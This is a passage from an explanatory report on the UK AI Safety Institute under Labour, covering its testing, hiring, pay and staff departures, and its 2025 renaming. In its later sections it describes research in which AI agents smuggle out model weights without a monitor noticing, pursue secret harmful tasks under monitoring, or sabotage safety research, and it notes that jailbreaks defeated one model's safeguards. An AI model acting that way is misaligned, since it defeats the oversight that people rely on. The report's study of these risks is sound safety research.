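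He returned to government work under Labour. His government biography, *Henry De Zoete*, records that he served on a working group for the health department's ten-year plan in 2024 and 2025. He rejoined the civil service in March 2026 as a part-time adviser in DSIT, and that August he became the Institute's director, as reported in UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

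The circumstances of Rajkumar's departure are less clear. He had been the department's only researcher with frontier AI experience when Hogarth arrived, and he advised the technology secretary directly. On 5 August 2024 he announced on X that he had left the civil service, and called his time there "an honour and a privilege". Hogarth and Clifford paid tribute to him in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Later that month Coulter reported for Reuters, citing three sources close to the department, that Kyle had sacked him in July.

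The two accounts are compatible, since Rajkumar did not say why he had left. Having three sources makes the claim that Kyle removed him more credible, but all three were anonymous, and the government's statement to Reuters did not address the matter. If the sources were right, Kyle removed one of the Institute's founders within weeks of taking over, even though he was a civil servant. Coulter noted that new governments often bring in their own advisers. In practice, a permanent contract seems to protect someone who manages a budget or a team better than someone who only advises one minister.

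Clifford had also worked closely with Sunak, who made him his representative for the Bletchley summit, but Labour promoted him. In July Kyle asked him to write a plan for using AI across the economy and public services. The Stack's *UK PM’s AI tsar is stepping down* reported that he later became Starmer's AI adviser and left at the end of July 2025 for personal reasons. The Institute had lost its two best-placed supporters among the advisers, but Clifford, who had helped to set it up, had the new government's attention.

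### Tests, tools and grants

The Institute's testing continued through the election. The subjects Ilott and Leung listed in November 2024, including the ability of AI agents to act on their own, had all been on its agenda under Sunak. Its interest in agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, had grown in the spring. In May it had reported that its agents ranked in the top three on GAIA, a public test for AI assistants, and that its teams were designing tasks to track whether agents could help with a cybercrime from start to finish.

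Ilott and Leung also explained how the tests worked. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model to gauge its abilities quickly. Experts in a particular threat then questioned it at length in realistic scenarios. The slowest method was the "human uplift" study, which resembled a medical trial. Ordinary users, such as novices or computer science students, attempted a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measured how much it improved their performance. This method comes closest to measuring what matters to a government, because a model can score well on a test and still be little help to an amateur.

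The review covered a year, about eight months of which fell before the election. It is therefore better evidence that the work continued than that Labour expanded it. The organisation also wrote the review to mark its own anniversary, and gave no results for individual models.

Donelan's agreement with the Americans had led to several joint testing exercises by November. MLex's *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* described the joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one of the first real signs of collaboration between the new institutes. In December the British and American institutes published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1.

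Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Anthropic test also covered safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases, much as basic jailbreaks had with the models the Institute tested in April. OpenAI's model did about as well as earlier models on most of the hacking tests but solved some cryptography challenges that none of them had solved. Neither result gave ministers cause for alarm, but the jailbreak finding was more worrying because it suggested that safeguards had not become much harder to defeat even as the models improved.

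The publications also named the models tested, which the Institute had refused to do in May. They gave part of the list that Greg Clark's committee had asked for, and showed that two of the leading American companies had let the Institute see a model before its release. But they came out after the models did, so the public could not use them to judge whether a release was wise. They also did not identify any company that had refused early access. In December, Kyle told MPs that the Institute's relationships with the companies were "extremely commercially sensitive", almost the same phrase that Donelan had used in April.

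Most of the Institute's other work also continued. In November it added dozens of ready-made tests to Inspect, its free testing tool, which other governments and some leading AI companies were by then using. It was funding research on AI's risks to society, the subject of the grants programme announced in May, though it is unclear whether the programme itself continued. It had also launched a bounty for new tests, and it invited outside researchers to work with it on safeguards and on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

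International projects survived too. In May the AI Safety Institute had said that it wanted to build a network of similar bodies, and by November the network linked ten of them, according to Ilott and Leung. It met for the first time that month in San Francisco, shortly after Donald Trump's election victory had put the future of the American host institute in doubt. The UK Institute continued to provide the secretariat for Bengio's scientific report, whose final version came out in January 2025. It was also preparing a conference where the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments could compare their safety policies.

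The future of the Institute's San Francisco office was in doubt. Ministers had announced it in May and planned to open it over the summer. In late August Coulter reported, citing a single source close to the department, that the government was considering scrapping it. The office would have paid market rates, estimated at more than $100,000 a person, which made it an easy target for a government looking for savings. Ilott and Leung did not mention the office in November. They probably would have if it had been open and hiring, though the omission does not show that ministers had cancelled it.

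### The computers Labour did not pay for

In early August 2024 the government shelved £1.3 billion of technology projects that the Conservatives had announced within the previous year. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that £800 million of this was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, about 50 times faster than any in the country. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for it. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, the national programme that gives researchers computing power for AI.

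The department said its budget had never included the money. Kyle was still angry about this in November, when he told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that nobody had been able to show him "a single piece of paper" from the department confirming the funding. He denied having cut anything, "because the programme did not exist in the first place". As he saw it, he could have taken the money from other parts of his budget, looked for new money that was not there, or kept talking about an unfunded computer.

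The Conservatives disputed this. Andrew Griffith, a science minister until the election, said officials had advised that the department was likely to underspend that year. This was a weak answer to Kyle's point, because money left over in one year does not pay for a machine that takes several years to build and run. But Kyle's account leaves out that the decision was partly a choice about priorities, as shown by his own first option, which was to take the money from elsewhere in the department.

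A further £300 million for the AI Research Resource was safe because the department had already received and distributed it, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. The Institute was relying on the programme for much of its future computing power, so the cuts reduced what it might have had later but did not affect machines already under way, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. In May Hogarth had cited a £1.5 billion government investment in AI computing, and it is unclear how much of that sum was in the shelved plans.

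Sunak's government had announced both the Institute and the Edinburgh supercomputer with some fanfare, but the Institute was much cheaper to keep. It was small and already had a budget and staff, so ministers would have had to move or dismiss people to close it, for a modest saving. To stop the supercomputer, they only had to decline to find £800 million. The Institute's survival in the summer of 2024 is therefore not strong evidence that Labour valued it more than other inherited projects.

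One of Coulter's sources had expected Labour to be harsher on AI safety, arguing that the party always needed to look different from the Conservatives and that "reining in the AI safety stuff" was an easy way to do it. The prediction was reasonable, but ministers targeted spending on computers and industry before safety research. Kyle also told MPs that he had stopped some of the schemes his department inherited while he looked for better ways to help businesses adopt digital technology.

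The government revived some of the computing plans in June 2025, when it announced up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, close to what it had declined to spend ten months earlier. Research Live's *Government’s AI adviser to depart for personal reasons* put the total set aside for AI in that month's spending review at £2 billion. The delay still set Edinburgh back most of a year and gave the university good reason to distrust a minister's announcement until the Treasury had confirmed it.

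### What Kyle thought the Institute was for

Kyle praised the Institute more warmly than he needed to, telling the Lords that it had been "a real success" and that Sunak had been wise to set it up. In December, he told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Institute's safety research was keeping pace with the companies' own most advanced work (*Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister now on the committee, welcomed the "continuity of mission" in the department as a whole. Crediting Sunak in public made it easier for both parties to support the Institute, but also made it harder for Kyle to abandon it later.

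Kyle saw a narrower purpose for the Institute than its founding paper had. The Institute would examine the most advanced models before their release, and the regulators for medicine, energy and other fields would deal with AI once people were using it. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP on the committee, worried about the gap between the two. She pointed out that an AI system can change after its launch, and that responsibility for it may pass from one regulator to another as it does. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Kyle to reply in writing.

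He also promised more than the tests could deliver. He told MPs that the Institute's testing makes sure that "all the issues you can imagine are taken care of before deployment". A few weeks earlier, Ilott and Leung had written that their tests were not safety certificates and that they never endorsed a model as safe. They called testing a new science and said they needed several methods to get a full view of any one model's risks. A minister who believes that testing removes the danger may not see why he needs other protections.

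Kyle planned a law to make the Institute an arm's-length body, so that no minister could play games with it, "including me". In the same answer he said he wanted American and British companies to build the most powerful models first, with safety "baked in at the outset", and the Institute to work alongside them to that end. When Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked whether the Institute would have "teeth" if it found a model unsafe, Kyle talked about its legal status, other regulators and working with other countries, but did not promise it the power to stop a release.

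Kyle valued the Institute partly as a way to build public confidence in AI. He told the Lords that he had asked Lord Sainsbury, a science minister under Tony Blair, about genetically modified crops, and had concluded that the government lost that argument and set British science back for years. He feared the same would happen with AI if people thought it unsafe. The Conservatives had made a similar case for safety when they launched the Taskforce in April 2023. Kyle also named the Institute's staff among the experts who could help the department make its own AI services safer. This brought their expertise a little closer to the public services work that the Institute had given up when it stopped being a taskforce.

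Clifford delivered his *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025. It was mainly about growth, with proposals for data centres, skills and the use of AI in public services, but one of its 50 recommendations was that the government continue to support and expand the Institute. It listed model testing, the basic science of AI safety, and work on how society can withstand AI's effects as research to protect. The last of these went beyond the pre-release testing that Kyle had emphasised to MPs. The government accepted all 50, which made the Institute's growth official policy under Labour.

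The acceptance did not settle how much money the Institute would get. In its October Budget the government had given DSIT £15.1 billion for 2025–26 and raised its research budget by 8.5 per cent in real terms. Kyle told the Lords the following week that the Institute "is being invested in", but gave no figure. In December he told MPs that he had not yet divided up the increase. He also warned that new priorities would mean dropping some old ones, and said the department was still working out which.

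## How the Institute hires, pays and keeps its staff

More money would help the Institute only if it could find people to hire. When Labour took office, the Institute still had much of its 2024 hiring to do. Good candidates could earn more at AI companies and could start there sooner, because the civil service hires slowly and under rules that do not apply to private laboratories.

### The ordinary rule

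Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, departments must choose civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. They advertise the job, judge applicants against the criteria in the advert and record how they decided. The Civil Service Commission, a regulator independent of ministers, audits the departments. A commissioner chairs the recruitment for senior posts from start to finish, according to the Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024).

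The Institute looked for a new director in June 2026. According to its advert for the post, *Director AISI*, applicants sent a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Shortlisted candidates then had a "fireside chat", a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a panel interview. The successful candidate needed security clearance. The new director was in post by August.

Two months may be a reasonable time to hire the head of a 200-person organisation, but AI specialists expect to be hired much faster. In their field, applicants normally start work one week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). A department that takes two months will mostly interview people whom no other employer has hired by then.

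Ordinary competitions can also miss the right person. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior adviser on AI risk at the Institute, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that name-blind recruitment and standardised panels, though well meant, could make it harder to spot talent in a narrow technical field. Research groups judge people largely by their papers and code, which a panel would struggle to look up without a name.

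### The arrangement of 2024

Section 12 of the act also lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments and "highly specialist skills". The Civil Service Commission (2025) reported to Parliament that departments appointed 60,544 people in 2024–25, of whom 4,498, or about 7 per cent, were appointed by exception.

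Departments can make many of these appointments themselves, for up to two years. But they need the Commission's agreement in advance to appoint anyone at director level, or anyone in a more junior job who earns as much as a director. The second condition was a problem for the Institute because the upper half of its technical pay scale is above £100,000, the minimum salary in its June 2026 advert for a director. To hire a senior software engineer by exception, the Institute would therefore have needed a separate business case and the Commission's agreement.

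DSIT took the problem to the Commission in 2024. The Commission gives only the year, so this could have happened under either government. The department argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal, and that the jobs needed AI skills it could not find elsewhere in government.

The solution was a class approval, which lets a department make several appointments by exception, under set conditions, without seeking approval for each one or knowing in advance whom it will appoint. A "bulk approval" covers only people the department has already named, so it would have been little use to the Institute, which wanted to make an offer within days of meeting someone.

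The Institute set up a selection process with several technical and behavioural interviews. The Civil Service Commission began with a small pilot that let the Institute hire a few people in specified kinds of role, on condition that it used both kinds of interview. The Institute reported on its appointments, and once the Commission was satisfied that they met the conditions, it expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. The Commission called this "earned autonomy" and has since offered the approach to other organisations.

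The Commission issued only ten class approvals across the civil service in 2024–25, including one that let the Ministry of Defence bring Australians into Britain's nuclear submarine programme for up to five years. Most requests still went through one at a time. *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025), by the Commission's chief executive, reports 442 cases between January and November 2025, 176 of them at or above director level.

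The arrangement also had some protection from politics, because a new minister could not simply cancel the approval of the Commission, an independent regulator. But the larger allowance belonged to DSIT, and it is unclear whether it moved to the Cabinet Office with the Institute in July 2026. In its 2024–25 recruitment audits, the Commission rated DSIT "fair" and the Cabinet Office "needs improvement", the lowest rating any department received that year.

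### Two-year contracts

The Civil Service Commission publishes the names of people whom departments appoint under class approvals at director-level pay or above. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* has 33 entries dated between April and October 2025, and 15 of them are for the Institute. They include its heads of testing and alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), its chief information security officer, and several research and software engineers. The list leaves out lower-paid staff and names withheld for confidentiality, so the Institute probably hired more people this way.

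All 15 were temporary appointments approved for 24 months. The other 18 entries came from three programmes in other parts of government and one elsewhere in DSIT. All 18 were secondments, in which someone employed elsewhere works in government for a time. The Institute was therefore the only body on the list using class approvals to recruit directly from outside.

"Temporary" is an odd description of a head of testing, since the Institute will need one for as long as it exists. The "highly specialist skills" category sounds more suitable, but departments rarely use it, and the Commission considered only five such requests in 2024–25. The practical advantage of a temporary appointment is that the rules allow it to become permanent if the Commission approves a fair and merit-based process for assessing the appointee. The specialist category has no equivalent provision.

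People appointed by exception are civil servants, so a change of government does not end their jobs, but their contracts run out within a single parliament. A government that wanted a smaller Institute could let those contracts lapse without dismissing anyone or announcing a decision.

The 15 contracts will start to run out around April 2027. Any two-year contract that began in the second half of 2024 would have ended in the second half of 2026, just as the Institute was changing departments. The Commission usually agrees to extensions. Of 49 requests at director-level pay in 2024–25, it approved 41 in full and six in part. But most of those were for secondments, and a researcher with another offer may not wait for approval.

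Short contracts suit some academics and company researchers, who may be willing to spend two years in government but not ten. The Institute seems to accept this even at the top. In June 2026 it set non-binding expectations for how long its leaders would stay. It expected its next director to stay for at least three years, but the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, the advert for the director's scientific counterpart, asked for only one.

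### What the Institute pays

The Institute pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance". It sets their pay outside the government's standard framework for digital and data jobs because, it says, the work needs deep expertise in frontier AI. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to researchers and engineers, lists five levels, with most offers between £65,000 and £145,000.

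| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The allowance makes up nearly two-fifths of pay at the bottom of the scale and almost half at the top. It lets the Institute compete for specialists while keeping their base salaries much lower. This also saves money on pensions, because the government contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary but nothing for the allowance. For someone at level 7, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, roughly half what it would be if their total pay of £145,000 counted.

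The chief research officer's pay is on a different scale. The June 2026 advert offered £230,000 to £240,000, with pension contributions on the full salary. The director's job, advertised at the same time, paid £100,000 to £162,500, although the two were to be "equal co-leaders". The chief research officer would earn at least £67,500 more than the director, who would deal with policy, national security and operations. This gap suggests that the government thought senior AI researchers much harder to hire than senior managers.

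The companies pay more, but it is difficult to say how much more. Their offers often include shares, which have no equivalent in government and whose value depends on how the company does. Official evidence of the gap is mostly indirect. The Taskforce said in 2023 that it could not match the companies' pay. The Civil Service Commission's 2024 review described an unnamed department that borrowed a systems engineer from outside because it could not match industry salaries. The engineer was an expert in running untrusted code safely, a skill the Institute also needs to test AI agents.

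The Institute pays researchers less than the companies do, but offers them the chance to influence government, freedom from "product pressure", opportunities to publish, plenty of computing power and early access to several unreleased models. The companies provide that access. If they withdrew it, the Institute would lose one of its better arguments for accepting a lower salary, as well as the ability to test models before release.

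### From dozens to about 200

The Institute has grown a great deal under Labour, though the published figures are sparse and do not all count the same people.

| Date | Technical staff | All staff |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 30 researchers | – |
| Autumn 2024 | – | "Dozens" |
| June 2026 | More than 100 | About 200 |
| September 2026 | – | "Hundreds" |

The two vaguest entries come from *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026), which announced that a member of staff was leaving the Institute for a charity and looked back on her two years at the Institute. The June 2026 figures, from the Institute's job adverts, imply that up to half the staff work on policy, operations and national security rather than research or engineering.

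The Institute's technical staff roughly tripled between the election and June 2026. The increase may be somewhat smaller, because the 2024 figure counts researchers and the later one may also include engineers in supporting roles. Even so, the growth is better evidence of Labour's commitment than the Institute's survival in the summer of 2024, when closing it would have saved little. The growth required ministers to keep finding money for new salaries and the department to keep making its case to the regulator.

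The Institute could also lose 30 people in a year, hire 30 others and still report "more than 100". There are no published figures for its staff turnover, vacancies or average length of service. The Commission's lists show who arrived and how long they had approval to stay, but not who left early.

### Where people go

The known departures are too few to give a turnover rate, but they include some of the Institute's most important people. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director. Irving's arrival from Google DeepMind had helped to persuade others to join. He had left by 13 October, when UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the programme for a committee hearing, listed him as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution.

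Jade Leung had given up her full-time role two weeks earlier. She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office. Oliver Ilott had moved to a more senior job in 2025, though he still held information sessions for people thinking of applying to be director or chief research officer. By mid-October 2026, none of the three was running the Institute or its research day to day. All three had stayed well beyond the 2024 election, so Labour's arrival is unlikely to explain their departures. Leung and Irving left their posts within three months of the second change of prime minister, but Leung's reasons were personal and there is no sign that Irving left for political reasons.

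Others went to non-profits that work on AI safety. Wallich joined the Constellation Institute, an American organisation that trains researchers in the field. Brigit Goebelbecker, who had helped plan the Institute's growth, became the first chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation in October 2026. The Institute loses experience when staff make such moves, but it gains contacts in organisations whose research it may use or fund.

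Staff might also leave for reasons other than pay. Wallich told GovInsider that rigid promotion structures frustrate people in the civil service. Security clearance is slow and restrictive, and an expert who has not lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified meetings. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*, by the South Korean journalist 이 (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that several of the Institute's staff had taken leave because of mental health difficulties. The article linked such cases to the strain of studying the dangers of AI every day.

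Moves to AI companies are harder to trace. A deputy director for international AI policy and a head of AI engineering left DSIT for Anthropic in 2025. DSIT's *Business appointment rules advice 2025*, which records the conditions the department set on officials' new jobs, does not identify either as Institute staff. It has only six entries for the whole department, so it is probably far from a complete list of leavers. The Institute may well have lost people to AI companies without any public record.

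### Two objections

Hiring by exception weakens open competition. People who already know the Institute's staff are more likely to hear about a job, and a stronger applicant may never get the chance to apply. In its 2024 review, the Commission advised departments to fill jobs held by exception through full competition as soon as possible, and criticised some for requesting the maximum two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner. The review did not cover appointments at the Institute's higher salaries, but all 15 people on the 2025 list had approval for the full two years.

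The review followed public interest in several appointments made after the election. The Commission reminded departments that people who had worked for or donated to a political party could still become civil servants if the department did proper background checks. It was "largely satisfied" overall. Departments had made 550 appointments by exception in July and August 2024, about half the usual number, and the Commission found two breaches, both minor.

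In its defence, the Commission says that the interviews, reporting, limits on roles and publication of names keep standards up at the Institute. Owen said the regulator had helped "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles flexibly. These safeguards make it unlikely that the Institute is hiring unqualified people or a minister's friends, and the published jobs are nearly all technical or managerial. The safeguards do less to ensure that everyone qualified hears about a vacancy. The Institute's public invitation to researchers helps with that, though researchers who respond are expressing interest, not competing for a particular job.

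The other objection is that the Institute is too close to the companies. It recruits from the laboratories whose models it tests, and any staff who hope to work for those laboratories later might be reluctant to upset them. In September 2026, according to the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah raised a similar concern about another body, ARIA, when she wrote to Narayan about the role of its chair, Matt Clifford, at Anthropic.

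The main safeguard is the business appointment rules, which let a department set conditions when an official takes an outside job. From October 2025, the Civil Service Commission was due to scrutinise independently how departments apply these rules, according to its *New Recruitment Principles Training Workshops*. The two moves to Anthropic show how much the conditions can vary. DSIT told the policy official to withdraw from live policy discussions at once, to avoid dealing with the British government for three months after leaving, and not to lobby specifically for Anthropic's benefit for a year. She could still work on the non-binding memorandum of understanding between the company and the government.

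The engineer started at Anthropic the day after he left the civil service. His conditions included no waiting period, but they barred him from using privileged information and, while he was still an official, from commercial discussions that might involve Anthropic. A tester at the Institute who left on similar terms could work on a company's models one day and join the company the next. Because the Institute uses two-year contracts, many of its staff will regularly be thinking about their next job.

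## The change of name and remit in February 2025

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and defence officials, that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He gave it new work on crime and ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, but promised that its work would not change. Given those changes, the promise cannot be literally true, though it was closer to the truth than many critics thought.

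### What Kyle announced

Kyle explained the change four times in ten days, in his speech, a press release, a letter to Chi Onwurah and a written statement to Parliament. The wording differed each time, and anyone who read only the press release would have got the wrong idea about one important subject.

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the new name reflected. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and would study the use of AI in crimes including the making of child abuse images. The Institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research,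 a research programme. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government also announced a partnership with Anthropic.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle described the institute's staff as scientists who were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". But he also said that they wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of very advanced systems would be "catastrophic". The government had left that danger out of the press release.

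Kyle had also told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including those that anyone can download. The Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry a few weeks earlier with a cheap and capable model. Britain would share the results with its allies but not discuss them in public. Kyle added, to reassure companies, that testing was not "a barrier to market access".

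On 24 February Kyle (2025) told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help businesses adopt AI responsibly. In his written statement that day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) claimed that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, a softer exclusion than the press release's. In both of that day's documents he repeated a warning from Yoshua Bengio's scientific report that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

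The word "security" also caused some confusion. In the Institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from attack, and "AI safety" as understanding and preventing almost any kind of harm from AI. By those definitions, the new name described only a small part of the Institute's work. But Kyle was using "security" as politicians usually do, to mean protecting the country and its people. That meaning covers weapons and crime, and can be stretched to cover an AI system that escapes human control.

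### The remit before and after

In May 2025 the Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, a detailed account of its research. The table compares the agenda with the aims in the founding paper of November 2023.

| Subject | November 2023 | May 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | Testing priority | Continues as "dual-use science", with no details | Kept |
| Cyber attacks | Testing priority | More than 80 automated tests, plus testing by experts | Kept |
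| Safeguards | Testing priority | A team that attacks companies' protections and studies better ones | Kept |
| Loss of control | Testing priority | Separate teams for autonomous systems and for control | Kept and expanded |
| Alignment | Not named, though the paper proposed research on "safer AI systems" | A team of its own | Added, but planned since February 2024 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of testing for both misuse and social harm | A "human influence" team | Kept |
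| Other effects on society | Democracy, trust, privacy, psychological harm | Overreliance on AI, jobs, markets, infrastructure | Kept, with different topics; privacy reduced |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of testing for social harm | No research area | Dropped |
| Crime other than hacking | No separate work | Criminal misuse team | Added |

The Institute warned that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and aims, so it may have been working on subjects missing from the agenda. For example, it gave no details of its research on chemical and biological misuse, but that work clearly continued. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reported that the Institute had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections against biological misuse and found dozens of weaknesses.

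The row on society is the hardest to judge. The Institute called its work on "societal resilience" a new activity for 2025, although it had promised to study AI's effects on society from the beginning. The older work seems to have split in two. Research on how AI influences individuals went to the human influence team, while research on institutions and the economy grew out of the grants programme that Sunak's government had announced in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, ministers designed those grants to "broaden the Institute's remit" to AI's effects on society as a whole. Until then, the Institute had concentrated on how models could be misused or cause harm by accident, according to the UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants*.

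Labour was already using words similar to "societal resilience" in October 2024, when the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* offered grants for "boosting society's resilience" against deepfakes, misinformation and cyber attacks. This weakens one criticism of the renaming in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025), which argued that Britain was erasing the vocabulary of AI safety and cited the Institute's replacement of "societal impacts" with the "obscure" phrase "societal resilience". Rachovitsa's other examples are stronger, because the Institute also removed references to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" from its public material, and neither phrase has an obvious equivalent in the new agenda.

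### How much work on bias there was to drop

The Institute's best-known work on bias dated from the Bletchley summit of 2023, and it published the details in February 2024. In one study, its researchers repeated earlier image-generator experiments on newer models and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes remained. When they asked for "a poor white person", some models still mostly produced faces that were not white.

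The other study, which Matt Clifford had described to MPs, tested career advice. The researchers invented teenagers with various interests and personalities, then changed only their sex or their parents' jobs. They asked the model to act as a friend who had got to know the teenager over time and to recommend a career. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13 and 74 per cent. The researchers chose careers because bad advice could affect a real user's future earnings.

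Kyle's remark that the staff were "not politicians" does not fit this experiment very well. Apart from counting, the experiment only requires someone to decide that advice should not depend on a parent's job, and few people in any party would disagree with that.

However, the Institute did little more work on bias. In the same publication it said it would build on the bias study by concentrating on AI's effects on people's minds and beliefs, and its summary of its testing priorities no longer mentioned bias. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards. The joint tests with the Americans later that year covered similar topics. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* lists no posts with titles about bias in the twelve months from February 2024. A small project may have continued without a publication, but the Institute had largely stopped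 working on bias while Sunak was still prime minister.

Kyle was therefore right that the work did not "centre on" bias, but wrong about "always", because the founding paper had promised tests for biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". Sunak had also said the Institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported. Freedom of speech was not among the founding paper's testing priorities, so excluding it made little practical difference.

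The exclusion of bias mattered, even if few people were working on it. In 2024 a researcher who wanted to test a new model for discrimination could cite the founding paper in support, but after Munich would have had to contradict the secretary of state. The exclusion also affected the choice of research questions. In the 2025 agenda, the human influence team still planned to study career advice from AI, but it would ask whether the advice improved or harmed users' wellbeing, not whether richer and poorer users got different advice.

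By Kyle's account, the two programmes he mentioned to Onwurah helped organisations to reduce bias and adopt AI responsibly. But neither gave a government team the job of testing the most advanced models for bias before their public release, which the Institute had been in a position to do.

### What the Institute worked on afterwards

By the end of 2025 the Institute had tested more than 30 models, compared with 16 a year earlier. Much of its research had little to do with crime or national defence in the ordinary sense.

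The best example is the new alignment team, whose first aim was to find ways of keeping AI systems honest even when they become far more capable than people. It planned to build on Geoffrey Irving's method of debate between AI systems. The team wanted to design debates that avoid a known flaw, which is that a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need an impossibly long time to find the mistake. It was also looking for mathematical proofs that a system will be honest if its training has "converged", or settled into a stable result. Such a proof is no use if real training never converges, so the team planned experiments to check whether it does.

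The Institute also paid for alignment research elsewhere. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants from the Alignment Project, a fund to which it and its partners had committed £27 million. In 2025 its own staff tested several of Anthropic's models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, for signs of misalignment. They later examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

Work on loss of control expanded too. In spring 2025 the Institute released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without help. The researchers broke self-replication down into smaller skills and wrote 50 tasks to measure them. In one, the AI system has to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI system noticing. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the success rate on its self-replication tests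 rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, though the Institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted.

The control team studied how to limit the damage from a system that does not share its makers' aims. It built imitations of AI companies' computer systems, gave AI agents a legitimate task and a secret harmful one, and checked whether monitoring caught them. Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave in 2026, that no AI developer had such protections when this research began. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced such monitors, though Irving did not claim that the Institute had caused the change.

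The Institute continued its research on persuasion. In December 2025 *Science* published the Institute's study of what makes AI persuasive, which had more than 76,000 participants. A few months earlier the Institute had reported on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters. In 2026 it published work on flattery by chatbots and on whether they admit to being AI when asked. All this research fits the concern with manipulation and democracy in the founding paper at least as well as it fits "security".

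The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the societal resilience team's first four subjects: dangerous overreliance on AI in services such as energy, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud, and instability in financial markets. The team was also interested in jobs, education, healthcare and justice. In early 2026 the Institute ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity.

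The grants programme that Labour opened in October 2024 also went ahead, and the Institute announced 20 awards in April 2025, about seven weeks after the renaming. The awards are only moderate evidence of what ministers wanted by then, because the Institute had planned to choose the winners by the end of January, before the renaming, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The Challenge Fund is better evidence, since the resilience team was inviting applications to it that summer.

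The criminal misuse team, which Kyle had said he was launching "today", took longer to start. In July 2025 the Institute was still advertising for someone to lead the team's work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). By then the Institute had a basic test. Its researchers collected requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money without triggering a company's internal controls, and reworded each one many times. They gave these requests to various models, and another AI system graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The Institute acknowledged that the test covered only text and single questions, and measured a model's willingness to help more than the value of the help.

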